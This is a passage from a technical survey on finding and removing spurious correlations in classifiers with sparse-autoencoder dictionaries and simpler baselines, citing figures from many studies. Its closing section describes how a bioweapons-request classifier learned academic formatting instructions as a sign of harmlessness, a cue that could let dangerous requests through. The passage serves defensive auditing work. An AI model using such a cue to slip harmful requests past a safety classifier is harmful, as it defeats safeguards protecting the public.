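Several studies show that automatic methods can reveal confounds. In *BlueGlass* (2025), people named the directions in an object detector's dictionary from the image regions that activated each one most. While doing so, they found a direction for hands that seemed to encode a spurious correlation. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) cut out the audio segments that explain a classifier's decisions, have language models describe them and extract the recurring concepts,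 which a person then reviews.

*S²COPE* (2026) examines a known confound. In a large collection of skin photographs, coloured calibration patches tend to appear beside benign lesions. The method produced concepts such as "orange circular marker" without any patch labels or artifact names. Filtering the training images by these concepts and retraining the probe reduced the errors caused by inserting a patch from 74.9% to 59.9%. But the researchers used patch labels to decide which groups of concepts to filter, so although the confound was among the concepts produced, the experiment doesn't show that a reader without the labels would have picked it out.

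The auditor therefore decides which concepts are illegitimate when reading their names, rather than at the start of the audit. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), which finds suspicious directions in the changes that further training makes to a network's weights, leaves this step to "domain-informed judgment". *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) gives it to a language model, which sorts a fixed vocabulary of concepts into relevant and irrelevant ones. A language model can work out that "woman" should not affect a prediction of hair colour, but it cannot tell from the name alone that a direction called "portrait" responds to blur.

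Once a name suggests a possible confound, the auditor can test for it directly. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a quick check for text classifiers. It uses examples that contain a cue but whose correct label isn't the one that usually goes with it. If the classifier predicts the usual label more often for these than for examples without the cue, it may be relying on the cue. To test whether a blond-hair classifier relies on gender, the auditor would compare how often it labels non-blond women and non-blond men as blond.

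Neither Adebayo and colleagues nor Cardozo and colleagues tested a sparse autoencoder. Researchers could easily adapt the user study to test one. They would plant a signal and show participants the twenty highest-ranked concept names from a spurious or a normal classifier, without telling them what the signal might be. The share of participants who identify the signal would measure how well the dictionary substitutes for already suspecting it. The share who blame some other concept in a normal classifier would measure how often plausible names lead people to see a shortcut that is not there.

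## Removing a suspected concept and measuring the effect

An auditor can test a flagged direction by removing it from the activations, which is called ablation, and measuring how the classifier's decisions change. If the direction carries a shortcut, accuracy should rise where the confound and the label disagree, as they do for blond men. It should fall slightly where they agree, because the shortcut was helping there. If the direction carries the attribute the classifier is meant to use, accuracy should fall in both cases.

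Removing a concept direction at the layer that feeds a linear classifier lowers the logit by that direction's contribution, so the auditor knows the size of the drop beforehand. The experiment shows whether the changed decisions are better, which requires test examples labeled for both the class and the confound.

### Nurses and professors

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Marks, Rager and colleagues (*Sparse Feature Circuits*, 2024) trained a probe to predict profession from the activations of Pythia 70M, a small language model. They used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a rule based on gender fit it perfectly, just as one based on profession did. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

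Their repair method, SHIFT, starts by ranking dictionary directions, but not by alignment score. Marks and colleagues had trained dictionaries for several components of every layer, and many of these directions sit earlier in the network than the probe, where an inner product with θ would mean little. They ranked directions by indirect effect:

effect of direction i = m(x with z_i set to 0) − m(x),

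where m is the probe's error on a biography x, measured as minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label. The effect includes everything the later layers do with the direction. Running the network again for every direction would take too long, so they estimated the effect from gradients at ten points between the direction's actual value and zero.

The ranking produced 67 directions. For each one, the researchers read the passages of ordinary text that activated it most and the words whose predicted probability changed most when they removed that direction. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. They set these 55 to zero and then, as an optional last step, retrained the probe on the same biased biographies.

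| Probe | Overall accuracy | Gender and profession agree | Gender and profession disagree | Worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 61.9% | 99.3% | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| 55 directions removed | 88.5% | 92.5% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 95.1% | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 92.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% |

The paper gives the overall and worst-group figures (another version puts the original probe at 63%). The two middle columns follow from its figures for how often the predictions matched profession and gender, because the four groups are the same size. As expected, accuracy rises a lot where gender and profession disagree and falls slightly where they agree.

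Retraining the probe further raised its accuracy on male nurses and female professors, even though it could have relearned the shortcut from any remaining gender information. Gender still predicted the label perfectly in the training biographies.

Marks and colleagues also checked their judgements against labels. They used the balanced set to choose the 55 directions that mattered most for predicting gender, and removing these again gave an overall accuracy of 88.5%. Almost no individual neurons had a meaning the researchers could recognise, and removing 55 neurons chosen with the help of the labels raised accuracy to only 75.5%.

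The experiment covers one pair of professions. The researchers had planted gender as the confound, so they already knew about it when they interpreted the concept directions. They also removed more than four fifths of the directions on the list.

### A task that needs no dictionary

Researchers who later repeated the experiment argued that the task is too easy to show much about dictionaries. Ten of the 55 directions belong to the embedding layer, where the network has looked up each word but not yet processed the sentence. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall, nearly as good as the 88.5% from removing all 55. Worst-group accuracy was 72.3% with the ten removed and 76.0% with all 55 removed. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% overall but 58.5% in the worst group.

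Without using a dictionary, they then deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies and trained a new probe on the remaining text. The probe reached 93.7% accuracy on the balanced test and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. After the same deletion, a probe on a different language model's averaged word embeddings reached 92.7%, so the task hardly requires a language model.

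The comparison is a little less one-sided than these figures make it look. The 93.7% came from a probe on the first layer of Pythia 70M. On the fourth layer, which Marks and colleagues used, deleting the words gave only 86.5%. Deleting gendered words also requires knowing that gender is the confound, whereas SHIFT in principle does not. But when a shortcut depends on a few words, an auditor can find it by checking which words raise the score most. A learned dictionary would be more useful for a confound that no word list captures, such as a flattering tone.

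### A score for removing spurious correlations

The experiment became the basis of a benchmark for dictionaries. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, give its formula:

score = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased).

The score is (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased), where A_biased is the original probe's accuracy on balanced data, A_ablated is its accuracy after the removal, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced data. A score of 0 means that the removal left accuracy unchanged, and 1 means that it raised accuracy to the level of the probe trained on balanced data. For SHIFT without retraining, the score would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

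The benchmark replaces the human reader with an automatic rule. It trains a second probe to predict gender and removes the directions that contribute most to that probe. The score therefore measures how well a dictionary isolates a confound that someone has already identified and labelled, not whether an auditor would have noticed it in a list of concept names.

Recent scores are very low. Gadgil and colleagues removed 20 directions from the fourth layer of Pythia 70M and tested four pairs of professions:

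| Dictionary | Professor or nurse | Architect or journalist | Surgeon or psychologist | Attorney or teacher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One large dictionary | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| Eight with different random starts | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Eight trained in sequence | 0.066 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.029 |

If the gap for professors and nurses was about 31 percentage points, as it was for Marks and colleagues, the best score of 0.066 corresponds to an improvement of only two points. The difference from SHIFT is probably due more to where the researchers removed directions, and how many, than to the quality of the dictionaries. SHIFT removed 55 directions across the whole network, including the word-level ones, and so stopped much of the gender information before it could spread. Removing twenty directions at one late layer may leave most of it in place.

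The second row of the table shows a problem with combining dictionaries. Eight dictionaries with different random starts may contain many near-copies of a gender direction, and Gadgil and colleagues suggest that removing 20 of them leaves others active. In the third row, each new dictionary is trained on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct, which reduces the duplication.

The score is unstable when the biased probe's accuracy is close to the oracle's. If the gap is 2 points, a chance difference of 1 point changes the score by 0.5. The score also uses overall accuracy, so it can hide a poor result in one group.

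### Finding bias concepts from a classifier's mistakes

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, a study from the University of Hamburg, applies concept removal to image classifiers without using labels for the confound. For each class, the researchers cut patches from the images that the classifier assigned to that class. They then learned ten concepts from the patches' activations using non-negative matrix factorization, which rules out negative amounts of any concept.

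The researchers then looked at what would have to change to correct the classifier's mistakes. Suppose it mistakes a landbird photographed over water for a waterbird. The landbird is in the picture, so the missing element is probably the background the classifier associates with landbirds. The researchers moved the activation in the direction that reduces the error fastest, split it into concepts again and noted which ones had switched on or off. A bias concept should switch on when they correct a false negative, such as this landbird, and switch off when they correct a false positive, such as a waterbird in a forest classified as a landbird.

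The bias score is the average of the net share of false negatives in which the concept switches on and the net share of false positives in which it switches off. The researchers removed every concept with a score above 0.55. As a control, they removed the same number of concepts at random.

| Classifier | Waterbirds, overall | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, overall | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
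| Original | 82.1% | 45.9% | 95.3% | 43.4% |
| Flagged concepts removed | 86.4% | 63.8% | 94.9% | 53.8% |
| Random concepts removed | 84.8% | 43.7% | 94.1% | 45.4% |

The result on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, is convincing because the flagged concepts showed vegetation for landbirds and open water for waterbirds, and removing random concepts did not help the worst group. The CelebA result is less certain because the worst-group figure for random removal varied widely between runs (45.4 ± 17.9). Both repairs also performed much worse than retraining the head on balanced data, which reached 92.9% on Waterbirds but used a larger network and required labels for the confound.

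The method resembles an alignment score because, with two classes and a linear head, correcting a false negative moves the activation along θ and correcting a false positive moves it the opposite way. The errors add information about which concepts were missing or present when the classifier went wrong.

The method can mistake the intended attribute for a bias, because it assumes that false negatives clearly show that attribute. For example, a classifier may reject a blond man because his hair is dark blond or badly lit. The correction would then add the concept for blond hair, and the method would flag that concept as a bias. One concept that the researchers often flagged for the "blond" class consists of patches of long blond hair. They think it captures the hair's shape and length, but the patches don't rule out colour.

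### Repairs with very little data

Delzer and Bender compared five repair methods under much harsher conditions. They trained their CelebA classifiers on 800 images and validated them on 200. In one version of the data, 98% of the people in each class had the same gender, with opposite genders in the two classes. In the other, only the blond class was skewed this way. Each minority group had eight training images and two validation images.

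One of the methods learns a concept activation vector v for gender and projects each activation so that everyone has the same amount of it. A related method leaves the activations alone and retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to v. Counterfactual knowledge distillation instead generates altered photographs that flip the classifier's decision. A teacher checks whether the hair really changed, and the photographs in which it did not become new training examples. These were the worst-group accuracies on CelebA:

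| Method | Imbalance in both classes | Imbalance in blond class only |
|---|---:|---:|
| No repair | 38.2% | 40.6% |
| Retraining the head on balanced images | 35.8% | 41.8% |
| Training that focuses on the worst group | 39.4% | 43.0% |
| Projecting out the gender direction | 38.8% | 55.8% |
| Penalising sensitivity to the gender direction | 55.8% | 66.1% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 52.1% | 67.9% |

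Retraining the head worked well on the full dataset but had almost no effect here. The balanced sample had only 32 images, and the network already classified all of them correctly, so there was little error left to learn from.

Counterfactual distillation did best across the study's datasets, but the comparison favours it. Bender helped develop the method, and a classifier trained on unbiased data replaced the human expert as its teacher. The other methods had the true gender labels but no such teacher.

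A group with only two validation images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes it hard to choose between versions of a repair. When the imbalance affected only the blond class, projecting out gender worked best at an intermediate layer, but selecting the layer using the validation images led to the first convolutional layer.

Delzer and Bender also tried to find the confound without labels, by clustering heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each decision. On CelebA, the clusters often separated photographs by background colour instead of gender. They suspect that background colour was correlated with hair colour in their small sample. The clustering may therefore have found a real shortcut other than the one the worst-group test measures.

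### Other repairs on faces and birds

In *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026) projected gender-related dictionary directions out of CLIP embeddings. This raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 73.4% to 85.2%. The result was almost the same when the method had to find the directions without information about gender.

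In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) found that rebuilding CelebA embeddings without the gender-related directions cut AUROC in the worst group from 0.755 to 0.528, close to chance. Projecting out a single gender axis, with an adjustment to protect the task, kept it at 0.752. Part of the loss may come from the rebuilding, which also discards the residual. An auditor can keep the residual by subtracting the suspect directions from the original embedding.

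Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues used 25 labelled images from each Waterbirds group to find the dictionary directions most correlated with the background (*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*). Removing 1% of the directions raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 83.3% in a ResNet-50 network. In AlexNet, an older network, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.2% to 41.2%, but retraining the head on the same number of labelled images gave 58.4%.

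### Why a successful repair does not confirm the name

Removing a concept direction can help the worst group without reducing the classifier's reliance on the suspected confound. In CelebA, the worst group is blond men, and the usual error is labeling them not blond. Anything that raises everyone's score will correct some of these errors. If a blond man scores −1 and the auditor removes a "dark background" direction that contributes −1.5, his score rises to 0.5 and he is classified as blond. Lowering the decision threshold by 1.5 would have had the same effect on him.

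The Hamburg study's figures suggest that removing the concept made the classifier more likely to label anyone blond. Accuracy on all blond people rose from 81.3% to 86.4%. Because so few of the blond people in the test set are men, this implies that accuracy on blond women rose from about 84% to 89%, while accuracy on blond men rose from 43% to 54%. The odds of a correct answer increased by a factor of about 1.5 in both groups, which is consistent with a general shift toward the blond label and is weak evidence that gender affects the classifier's decisions less than before.

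An auditor can check whether a shift in the decision threshold explains the improvement by resetting the threshold after the removal, so that the classifier calls the same share of people blond as before, then comparing the groups again. A threshold shift is less likely to explain the result of the nurse-and-professor experiment. Male nurses and female professors lie on opposite sides of the decision, so a change of threshold that helps one group hurts the other, yet the removal improved results for both.

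Even when a repair reduces a shortcut, the direction may represent something that is only correlated with the suspected confound. The concepts that *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* flagged on CelebA included lips, eye make-up, hairlines and dark backgrounds. Their average correlation with gender was only 0.16, compared with 0.12 for the other concepts, and none exceeded 0.4. The repair does not justify labeling any of them "gender".

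Removing many directions at once gives even less evidence that any one of them is named correctly. Ahsan and colleagues found that on Waterbirds the benefit leveled off and lasted until they had removed over 70% of the directions. The exact number therefore hardly matters to someone who only wants a better classifier. But if removing 1% and removing 70% work about equally well, the improvement cannot show that each removed direction represents the background. Removing directions one at a time, and comparing each effect with that of removing equally active random directions, would give better evidence that a name is correct.

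### Why a failed repair does not clear the classifier

In another test, the Hamburg researchers trained a classifier on handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit 95% of the time. Its worst-group accuracy was only 31.2%, which shows that it relied on colour. The method flagged concepts that matched the colours, but removing them lowered worst-group accuracy to 23.0%. The researchers suggest that the concepts also contained information about the digits' shapes, and that removing them therefore damaged evidence the classifier was supposed to use. The failed repair therefore does not show that colour was unimportant to the classifier.

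The earlier two-entry example is an extreme case because the mixed probe's weights, (1.6, 1.2), point exactly along "blonde woman" (0.8, 0.6). The probe did rely on gender, but projecting "blonde woman" out of the activations gives every person a score of 0, so the probe can no longer classify anyone. Projecting out "woman" (0, 1) instead leaves the hair entry intact.

The measured effect of removing a concept also depends on the value that replaces it. Suppose the mixed probe classifies a person as blond when the score is above 2. A blond woman scores 2.8, a blond man 1.6 and a non-blond woman 1.2, so the probe misclassifies the blond man. If the auditor sets the gender entry to 0 for everyone, all blond people score 1.6 and the probe rejects them all. If the auditor sets it to 1 for everyone, blond people score 2.8, the others score 1.2, and the probe makes no mistakes. Both replacements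 remove gender completely, but the first also requires a lower threshold, for instance 1, to classify everyone correctly.

A classifier may also have more than one shortcut. Bărbălau and colleagues cite earlier work showing that reducing one bias can amplify another. If removing the flagged direction makes a hair classifier rely less on gender but more on background colour, its worst-group accuracy may hardly change, even though the direction did carry a shortcut. Comparing scores before and after the removal for people who differ in gender but have similar hair and backgrounds would show the reduced reliance on gender.

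## Comparisons with simpler methods

On the nurse-and-professor task, deleting gendered words worked about as well as removing dictionary directions. Simpler methods might also be enough to find a shortcut, and most of them take much less work than training a dictionary and naming its directions.

### Probes built from dictionary directions

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 binary text classification tasks. Some were easy, such as detecting the phrase "living room". Others were to identify front-page headlines, judge whether a sentence is grammatical, or tell human writing from ChatGPT's. For each task, they trained ordinary probes on Gemma 2 9B's activation at the end of the text. They also trained probes on the z values from published dictionaries, using the 16 or 128 directions whose average activity differed most between the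 classes.

The ordinary methods were logistic regression and four alternatives, including a small neural network. To imitate a practitioner's choice, the researchers picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and measured its AUROC on test data. They did this with and without dictionary probes as options. With plenty of balanced training data, a dictionary probe had the highest validation AUROC on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including these probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

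The researchers expected dictionaries to help more under difficult conditions, because a probe limited to a few meaningful directions has fewer ways to fit noise. They tried four such conditions:

| Condition | Change to the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding dictionary probes |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain from adding dictionary probes |
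| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | Logistic regression better on average |
| Shifted inputs | Eight tasks with changes such as translated text or altered names | Logistic regression often better |

The "living room" task shows why shifted inputs were a problem. One direction detected the phrase almost perfectly in English (AUROC 0.99) but poorly in French (0.64), because it was not active on the French translation. A direction's name can therefore be right for the inputs an auditor has checked but wrong for others.

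The directions' descriptions were also an unreliable guide to which ones to keep. A language model ranked eight directions by how relevant their descriptions sounded for this task. The direction it ranked last, described as being about scientific experiments and laboratory equipment, had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French text.

Stronger baselines also removed most of the advantage that Bricken and colleagues reported in 2024 for dictionary probes that read a whole text. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, dictionary probes that used every word beat ordinary probes that used only the last word on 19.6% of tasks. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also learn how much weight to give each word.

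These are good reasons not to build a new classifier from dictionary directions, but they are weaker evidence against using them to audit an existing one. A dictionary may discard details that a classifier needs for accuracy and still contain a direction for the classifier's confound.

### Ranking unrelated text by the probe's score

Kantamneni and colleagues did use a dictionary to find a shortcut in the task of telling human writing from ChatGPT's. A single direction separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. Its automatic description was ["statistical or numerical data and measurements"], but the examples that activated it were mostly full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then checked the data and found that ChatGPT's texts ended more often in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space.

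They could have found the punctuation confound without the dictionary. They ran the ordinary logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) from an unrelated collection of text, and averaged its score for each token. Most of the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation marks, though the first was a marker for the start of a text and the third was the letter Q. Researchers usually name a dictionary direction by looking at the examples that activate it most, and this method does the same with the probe's own weight vector θ. It requires no labels for the confound, but someone still has to interpret the list.

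The second case concerned bad labels in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. One dictionary direction was active on ungrammatical text, including sentences that the dataset labels grammatical, such as "He will can go". Looking at the sentences where logistic regression most confidently disagreed with the labels led to the same discovery. A majority vote of three language models contradicted about 25% of the labels. Human judges in an earlier study had disagreed with 13%, so 25% may be too high.

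On the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the dictionary's single direction was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, which had learned from the wrong labels. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the direction must have been less accurate than logistic regression where the labels were right.

Ranking inputs by score can fail to show whether a probe relies on a confound. The earlier mixed probe, with weights (1.6, 1.2) for hair and gender, gives blonde women a score of 2.8 and blond men 1.6, so all its highest-scoring faces are women. The hair-only probe gives both groups a score of 2, but about 94% of its highest-scoring faces will also be women if the auditor ranks CelebA's training photographs. Its top 20 would contain no men about 29% of the time. If the pool had equal numbers of blond men and women, an all-women list would be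 strong evidence of a shortcut. The pool should therefore not share the training data's correlations, which is one reason to use unrelated text.

A single ranking also tends to show only the most prominent pattern. Kantamneni and colleagues note that a dictionary can in theory separate several patterns of different importance. They list other suspicious directions, including one that identified categories of news article with an AUROC of about 0.99, apparently from text length. They did not run the simple baseline on these cases, so a dictionary might have an advantage there. The database search of Balasubramanian and Feizi can also find secondary patterns, because it removes each concept it finds before searching again.

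### Heads with few nonzero weights

An older approach makes the classifier itself easier to read. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept a trained network fixed and replaced its head with one that has few nonzero weights. They trained the new head to minimise

prediction error + λ[(1 − α)·½ Σ θ_j² + α Σ |θ_j|].

The sum of absolute values pushes many weights to exactly zero, while the sum of squares helps give correlated entries similar weights. A larger λ gives a sparser head. The researchers trained heads with different values of λ and chose the sparsest one whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best.

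On ImageNet, a head using 20 to 30 entries per category was nearly as accurate as the original, which used all 2,048. On other tasks, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.4% for classifying ten types of scene, but rose from 72.7% to 77.1% for detecting insults.

Wong and colleagues then tested whether the largest weights explain a head's decisions. They measured its accuracy using only the highest-weighted entries (ten per category for ImageNet, five for text), and again using only the rest:

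| Task and head | All entries | Highest-weighted only | All the others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet, original | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Sentiment, original | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Sentiment, sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |
| Toxic comments, original | 83.3% | 55.4% | 57.9% |
| Toxic comments, sparse | 82.5% | 82.3% | 50.0% |

The original sentiment classifier did little better than guessing when it used only its five largest weights, and removing them barely reduced its performance. An auditor who read only those five would have learned very little about its decisions, and the same can happen with a short list of alignment scores.

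People also understood the sparse heads better. Wong and colleagues showed crowd workers five entries that a head used for an unnamed ImageNet category, each with its weight and a synthetic image that strongly activates it. The workers then picked which of three photographs they thought the classifier would score highest for that category. They were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse head and 35.6% for the original, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The gap remained when the right photograph came from a different category (57.3% and 30.6%), so recognising the object does not explain all of it.

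In a second study, workers looked at photographs from two ImageNet categories that strongly activated the same entry. They described any shared pattern and said whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. They could identify a pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse head than for the original head. The patterns included a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". When the researchers edited these patterns into other photographs, the sparse head consistently changed its prediction to the expected category, but the original head did so only sometimes. A smaller share of the sparse head's patterns came from the surroundings, so auditing the sparse head could understate how much the original relies on surroundings.

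The toxic-comment classifiers provide the best evidence that a sparse head can reveal an unexpected problem. One was known to treat the names of religious, national and sexual groups as signs of toxicity, and its developers had trained a second version to reduce this bias. The sparse head suggested that the second version had the opposite bias, since identity words made up 43% of the words Wong and colleagues displayed for the entries that counted against toxicity.

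One test added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse classifier had labelled correctly. This changed its answer to "not toxic" 74.4% of the time, and the original head labelled 62.2% of the same edited comments as not toxic. The printed examples started at scores of 0.51 or 0.52, just above the 0.5 threshold, so a small drop in score was enough to change the answer. Repeating the test with a neutral word would show how much of the effect comes from religion.

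A sparse head avoids dictionary training, but someone still has to interpret each entry. That can be difficult. Marks and colleagues could recognise a meaning in almost none of the neurons in a small language model.

### Counterfactual images

Another approach changes the input and observes which other classifiers react. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, used an autoencoder that compresses a face photograph into a vector z and rebuilds the photograph from it. They moved z in the direction that lowers one classifier's score fastest, usually until the score had fallen by 0.6. The rebuilt picture, called a counterfactual image, shows a similar face without some of the features the classifier was using. They then gave the pictures before and after the change to a second classifier and calculated

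relative change = change in the second classifier's score / change in the first classifier's score.

A value near 1 means that both scores fell together, and a value near 0 means that the second classifier hardly reacted.

To validate the method, they created an artificial shortcut by adding 0.3 times the score of an arched-eyebrows classifier to the score of a smiling classifier. On an example photograph, the relative change for arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. This was an easy test because they detected the shortcut with the same classifier they had used to create it.

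The results on existing classifiers are more informative. Among classifiers for 40 facial attributes, the ones for "pointy nose" and "smiling" were strongly aligned even though the two labels were only weakly correlated in the training data. The classifiers for "male" and "big nose" were weakly aligned despite a strong correlation between their labels. Someone relying on a table of label correlations would therefore have picked the wrong pair as the more closely aligned.

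The signal for blond hair and gender was so small that an auditor looking through 40 attributes could easily overlook it. The relative change between a standard blond-hair classifier and a "male" classifier was −0.052, so a fall of 0.6 in the blond score went with a rise of only about 0.03 in the male score. Training that focuses on the worst group changed the value to 0.025. The background signal in the waterbird task was clearer, at 0.35 for a standard classifier and 0.25 after the same kind of training.

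Cohen and colleagues describe two ways the method can mislead. The autoencoder may be unable to change the confound, which leaves the shortcut hidden. The second classifier may also rely on a shortcut. If a cow classifier and a chicken classifier both respond to beaches, they will appear aligned mostly because of the beaches rather than the animals.

### A separator trained on errors

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) trained a linear separator for each class to predict a classifier's mistakes from the CLIP embeddings of held-out images. The separator's weight vector points from images the classifier tends to get wrong towards those it tends to get right. Because CLIP also embeds text, the researchers could score candidate captions along the same direction to describe the error-prone images.

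They tested this on a classifier that sorts CelebA faces into "old" and "young". They chose training photographs with four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. The classifier was right about 90% of the time on old men and 92% on young women, but only 54% on old women and 57% on young men. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test images and 89% of those the separator flagged as likely errors. The captions for the hardest images mentioned women in the "old" class and men in the "young" class.

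The separator also detected the pattern in the unaltered CelebA data, where the correlation between age and gender is weaker. Women made up 39.5% of the old people in the data but 55.0% of the old people the classifier misclassified. Ranking images by the separator's score found the minority gender more reliably than ranking them by the classifier's confidence.

In a classifier that detects fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, the method suggested a problem that the researchers had not planted. The healthy images that the method flagged looked blurry, and many were taken in a position that radiographers use for patients too ill to stand. This position accounted for 38% of all healthy images, 55% of the healthy images that the classifier got wrong, and 60% of the flagged ones. Someone who looked through those errors without the method would have seen nearly the same pattern.

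Many errors on a group do not prove that the classifier uses a shortcut, since it may have seen too few examples of that group. When Jain and colleagues removed most of the training images of one type of object, such as beavers among aquatic mammals, their method found that group too. The separator finds only the most prominent kind of error in each class, and the captions can mention only attributes that someone put on a list, which for CelebA included "man" and "woman".

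### What each method needs and can find

Only worst-group accuracy requires labels for the confound itself, but the other methods have requirements of their own:

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can reveal without a suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | Labels for the class and the confound | Nothing beyond the labelled groups |
| Ranking inputs by score | A large, varied pool of unlabelled inputs | The most prominent pattern among high scores |
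| Sparse head | Labelled training data and a way to interpret entries | Patterns behind the few entries it uses |
| Counterfactual images | An image generator and classifiers for other attributes | Visible changes, and attributes those classifiers cover |
| Separator trained on errors | Held-out images with class labels, and candidate captions | The most prominent kind of error in each class |
| Concept dictionary | The classifier's weights and a dictionary for the same layer | Concepts that have a recognisable direction |

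The methods also fail in different situations. If every professor in the held-out data is a man and every nurse is a woman, a classifier that relies on gender makes no mistakes, so a separator trained on its errors has nothing to learn from. Ranking unrelated text or using a dictionary could still reveal the shortcut.

A dictionary's clearest potential advantage is in finding a confound that is missing from the auditor's inputs, such as another hospital's tag. Ranking those inputs cannot reveal the tag, and an image generator trained without such tags is unlikely to produce it. A dictionary learned from other data might have a direction for it.

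Researchers could compare the two methods by planting a strong shortcut and a weaker one in the same classifier, then giving one group of auditors a dictionary and another group a ranking of unrelated inputs, with equal time for both. Both groups should find the strong shortcut. The dictionary would be worth the extra work if the group using it found the weaker shortcut more often, without also reporting more shortcuts in a classifier with none planted.

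## Classifiers that screen for dangerous requests

Developers of language models use classifiers to block requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Concepts with negative alignment scores deserve particular attention in these classifiers, because a dangerous request may get through if it contains an irrelevant concept that the classifier treats as evidence of harmlessness.

### A formatting cue in a bioweapons classifier

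In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic found such a concept while training classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons. They describe the work as preliminary.

The study compared two kinds of logistic regression, both using the middle layer of a language model. One took a dictionary's z values as input, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. The other took the raw activations, with a penalty on the squared weights. The training prompts were synthetic, and the tests included several synthetic datasets and one written by people.

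A prompt consists of many tokens, each with its own activation, but these classifiers take a single vector as input. The researchers used either the last token's activation or the highest value of each entry across all tokens. With the highest values, the dictionary classifier matched or slightly beat the raw-activation classifier on the synthetic tests. On the human-written prompts, the last token worked better, possibly because taking the highest values gives the classifier about 100 times as many active directions per prompt, which makes it easier to overfit the synthetic data.

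To audit the dictionary classifier, the researchers looked at the texts that most activated its most important directions. One direction responded to instructions for formatting academic papers. It often had a large negative weight, so the classifier counted these instructions as evidence of harmlessness. The direction was active on 10–15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, and a strong majority of those prompts were harmless, so the classifier had learned a spurious correlation.

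The researchers then set this direction to zero and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on most test sets, but not on two synthetic ones, and it hardly changed on the human-written prompts. The test sets where it fell probably share the spurious correlation, so the drop does not justify using the direction. A more informative test would measure accuracy separately on harmful prompts that contain formatting instructions, where removing the shortcut should help. A test on altered prompts confirmed that both the dictionary classifier and the raw-activation classifier used the cue.

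### From the substitute to the original

The researchers read the weights of a substitute classifier trained on z values, but their finding also held for the classifier trained on raw activations, plausibly because both learned from the same prompts and had access to the same formatting cue. An auditor can therefore use a readable substitute to find spurious correlations in the training data that other classifiers may also have learned.

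A cue's weight in a substitute classifier does not measure how strongly the original classifier relies on that cue. One successful transfer is also too little evidence to estimate how often findings about the substitute also hold for the original.

For the last-token version, the auditor could check the raw-activation classifier directly by taking the inner product of its weights with the formatting direction. Taking the highest value of each entry across tokens makes this harder. If one token has the activation (1, 0), for "blond", and another has (0, 1), for "woman", the pooled vector is (1, 1). A dictionary might represent that vector mostly as "blonde woman", even though no single token has that activation and the text might be about a blond man and a dark-haired woman.

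### A classifier trained on what the dictionary missed

Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the residual alone, and it performed about as well as the classifiers trained on the dictionary values or the raw activations. An auditor who reads only the named directions may therefore be ignoring a part of the activation that is enough for the task on its own.

The researchers did not investigate the cause, but they suggest shrinkage, the tendency of a sparsity penalty to make z values too small. If a prompt contains one unit of a direction and the encoder records only 0.9, a tenth of the direction remains in the residual. A new classifier trained on the residual can give that tenth ten times the weight and recover the same signal. If shrinkage is the cause, the dictionary may have a direction for every relevant concept, but with z values that are too small.

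The result is less worrying than it looks for an existing classifier because its weights are fixed, so the leftover tenth of a direction supplies only a tenth of that direction's effect on the logit. The residual result shows what a classifier could learn from the residual, but an auditor can use θ·r to measure how much the audited classifier uses it.

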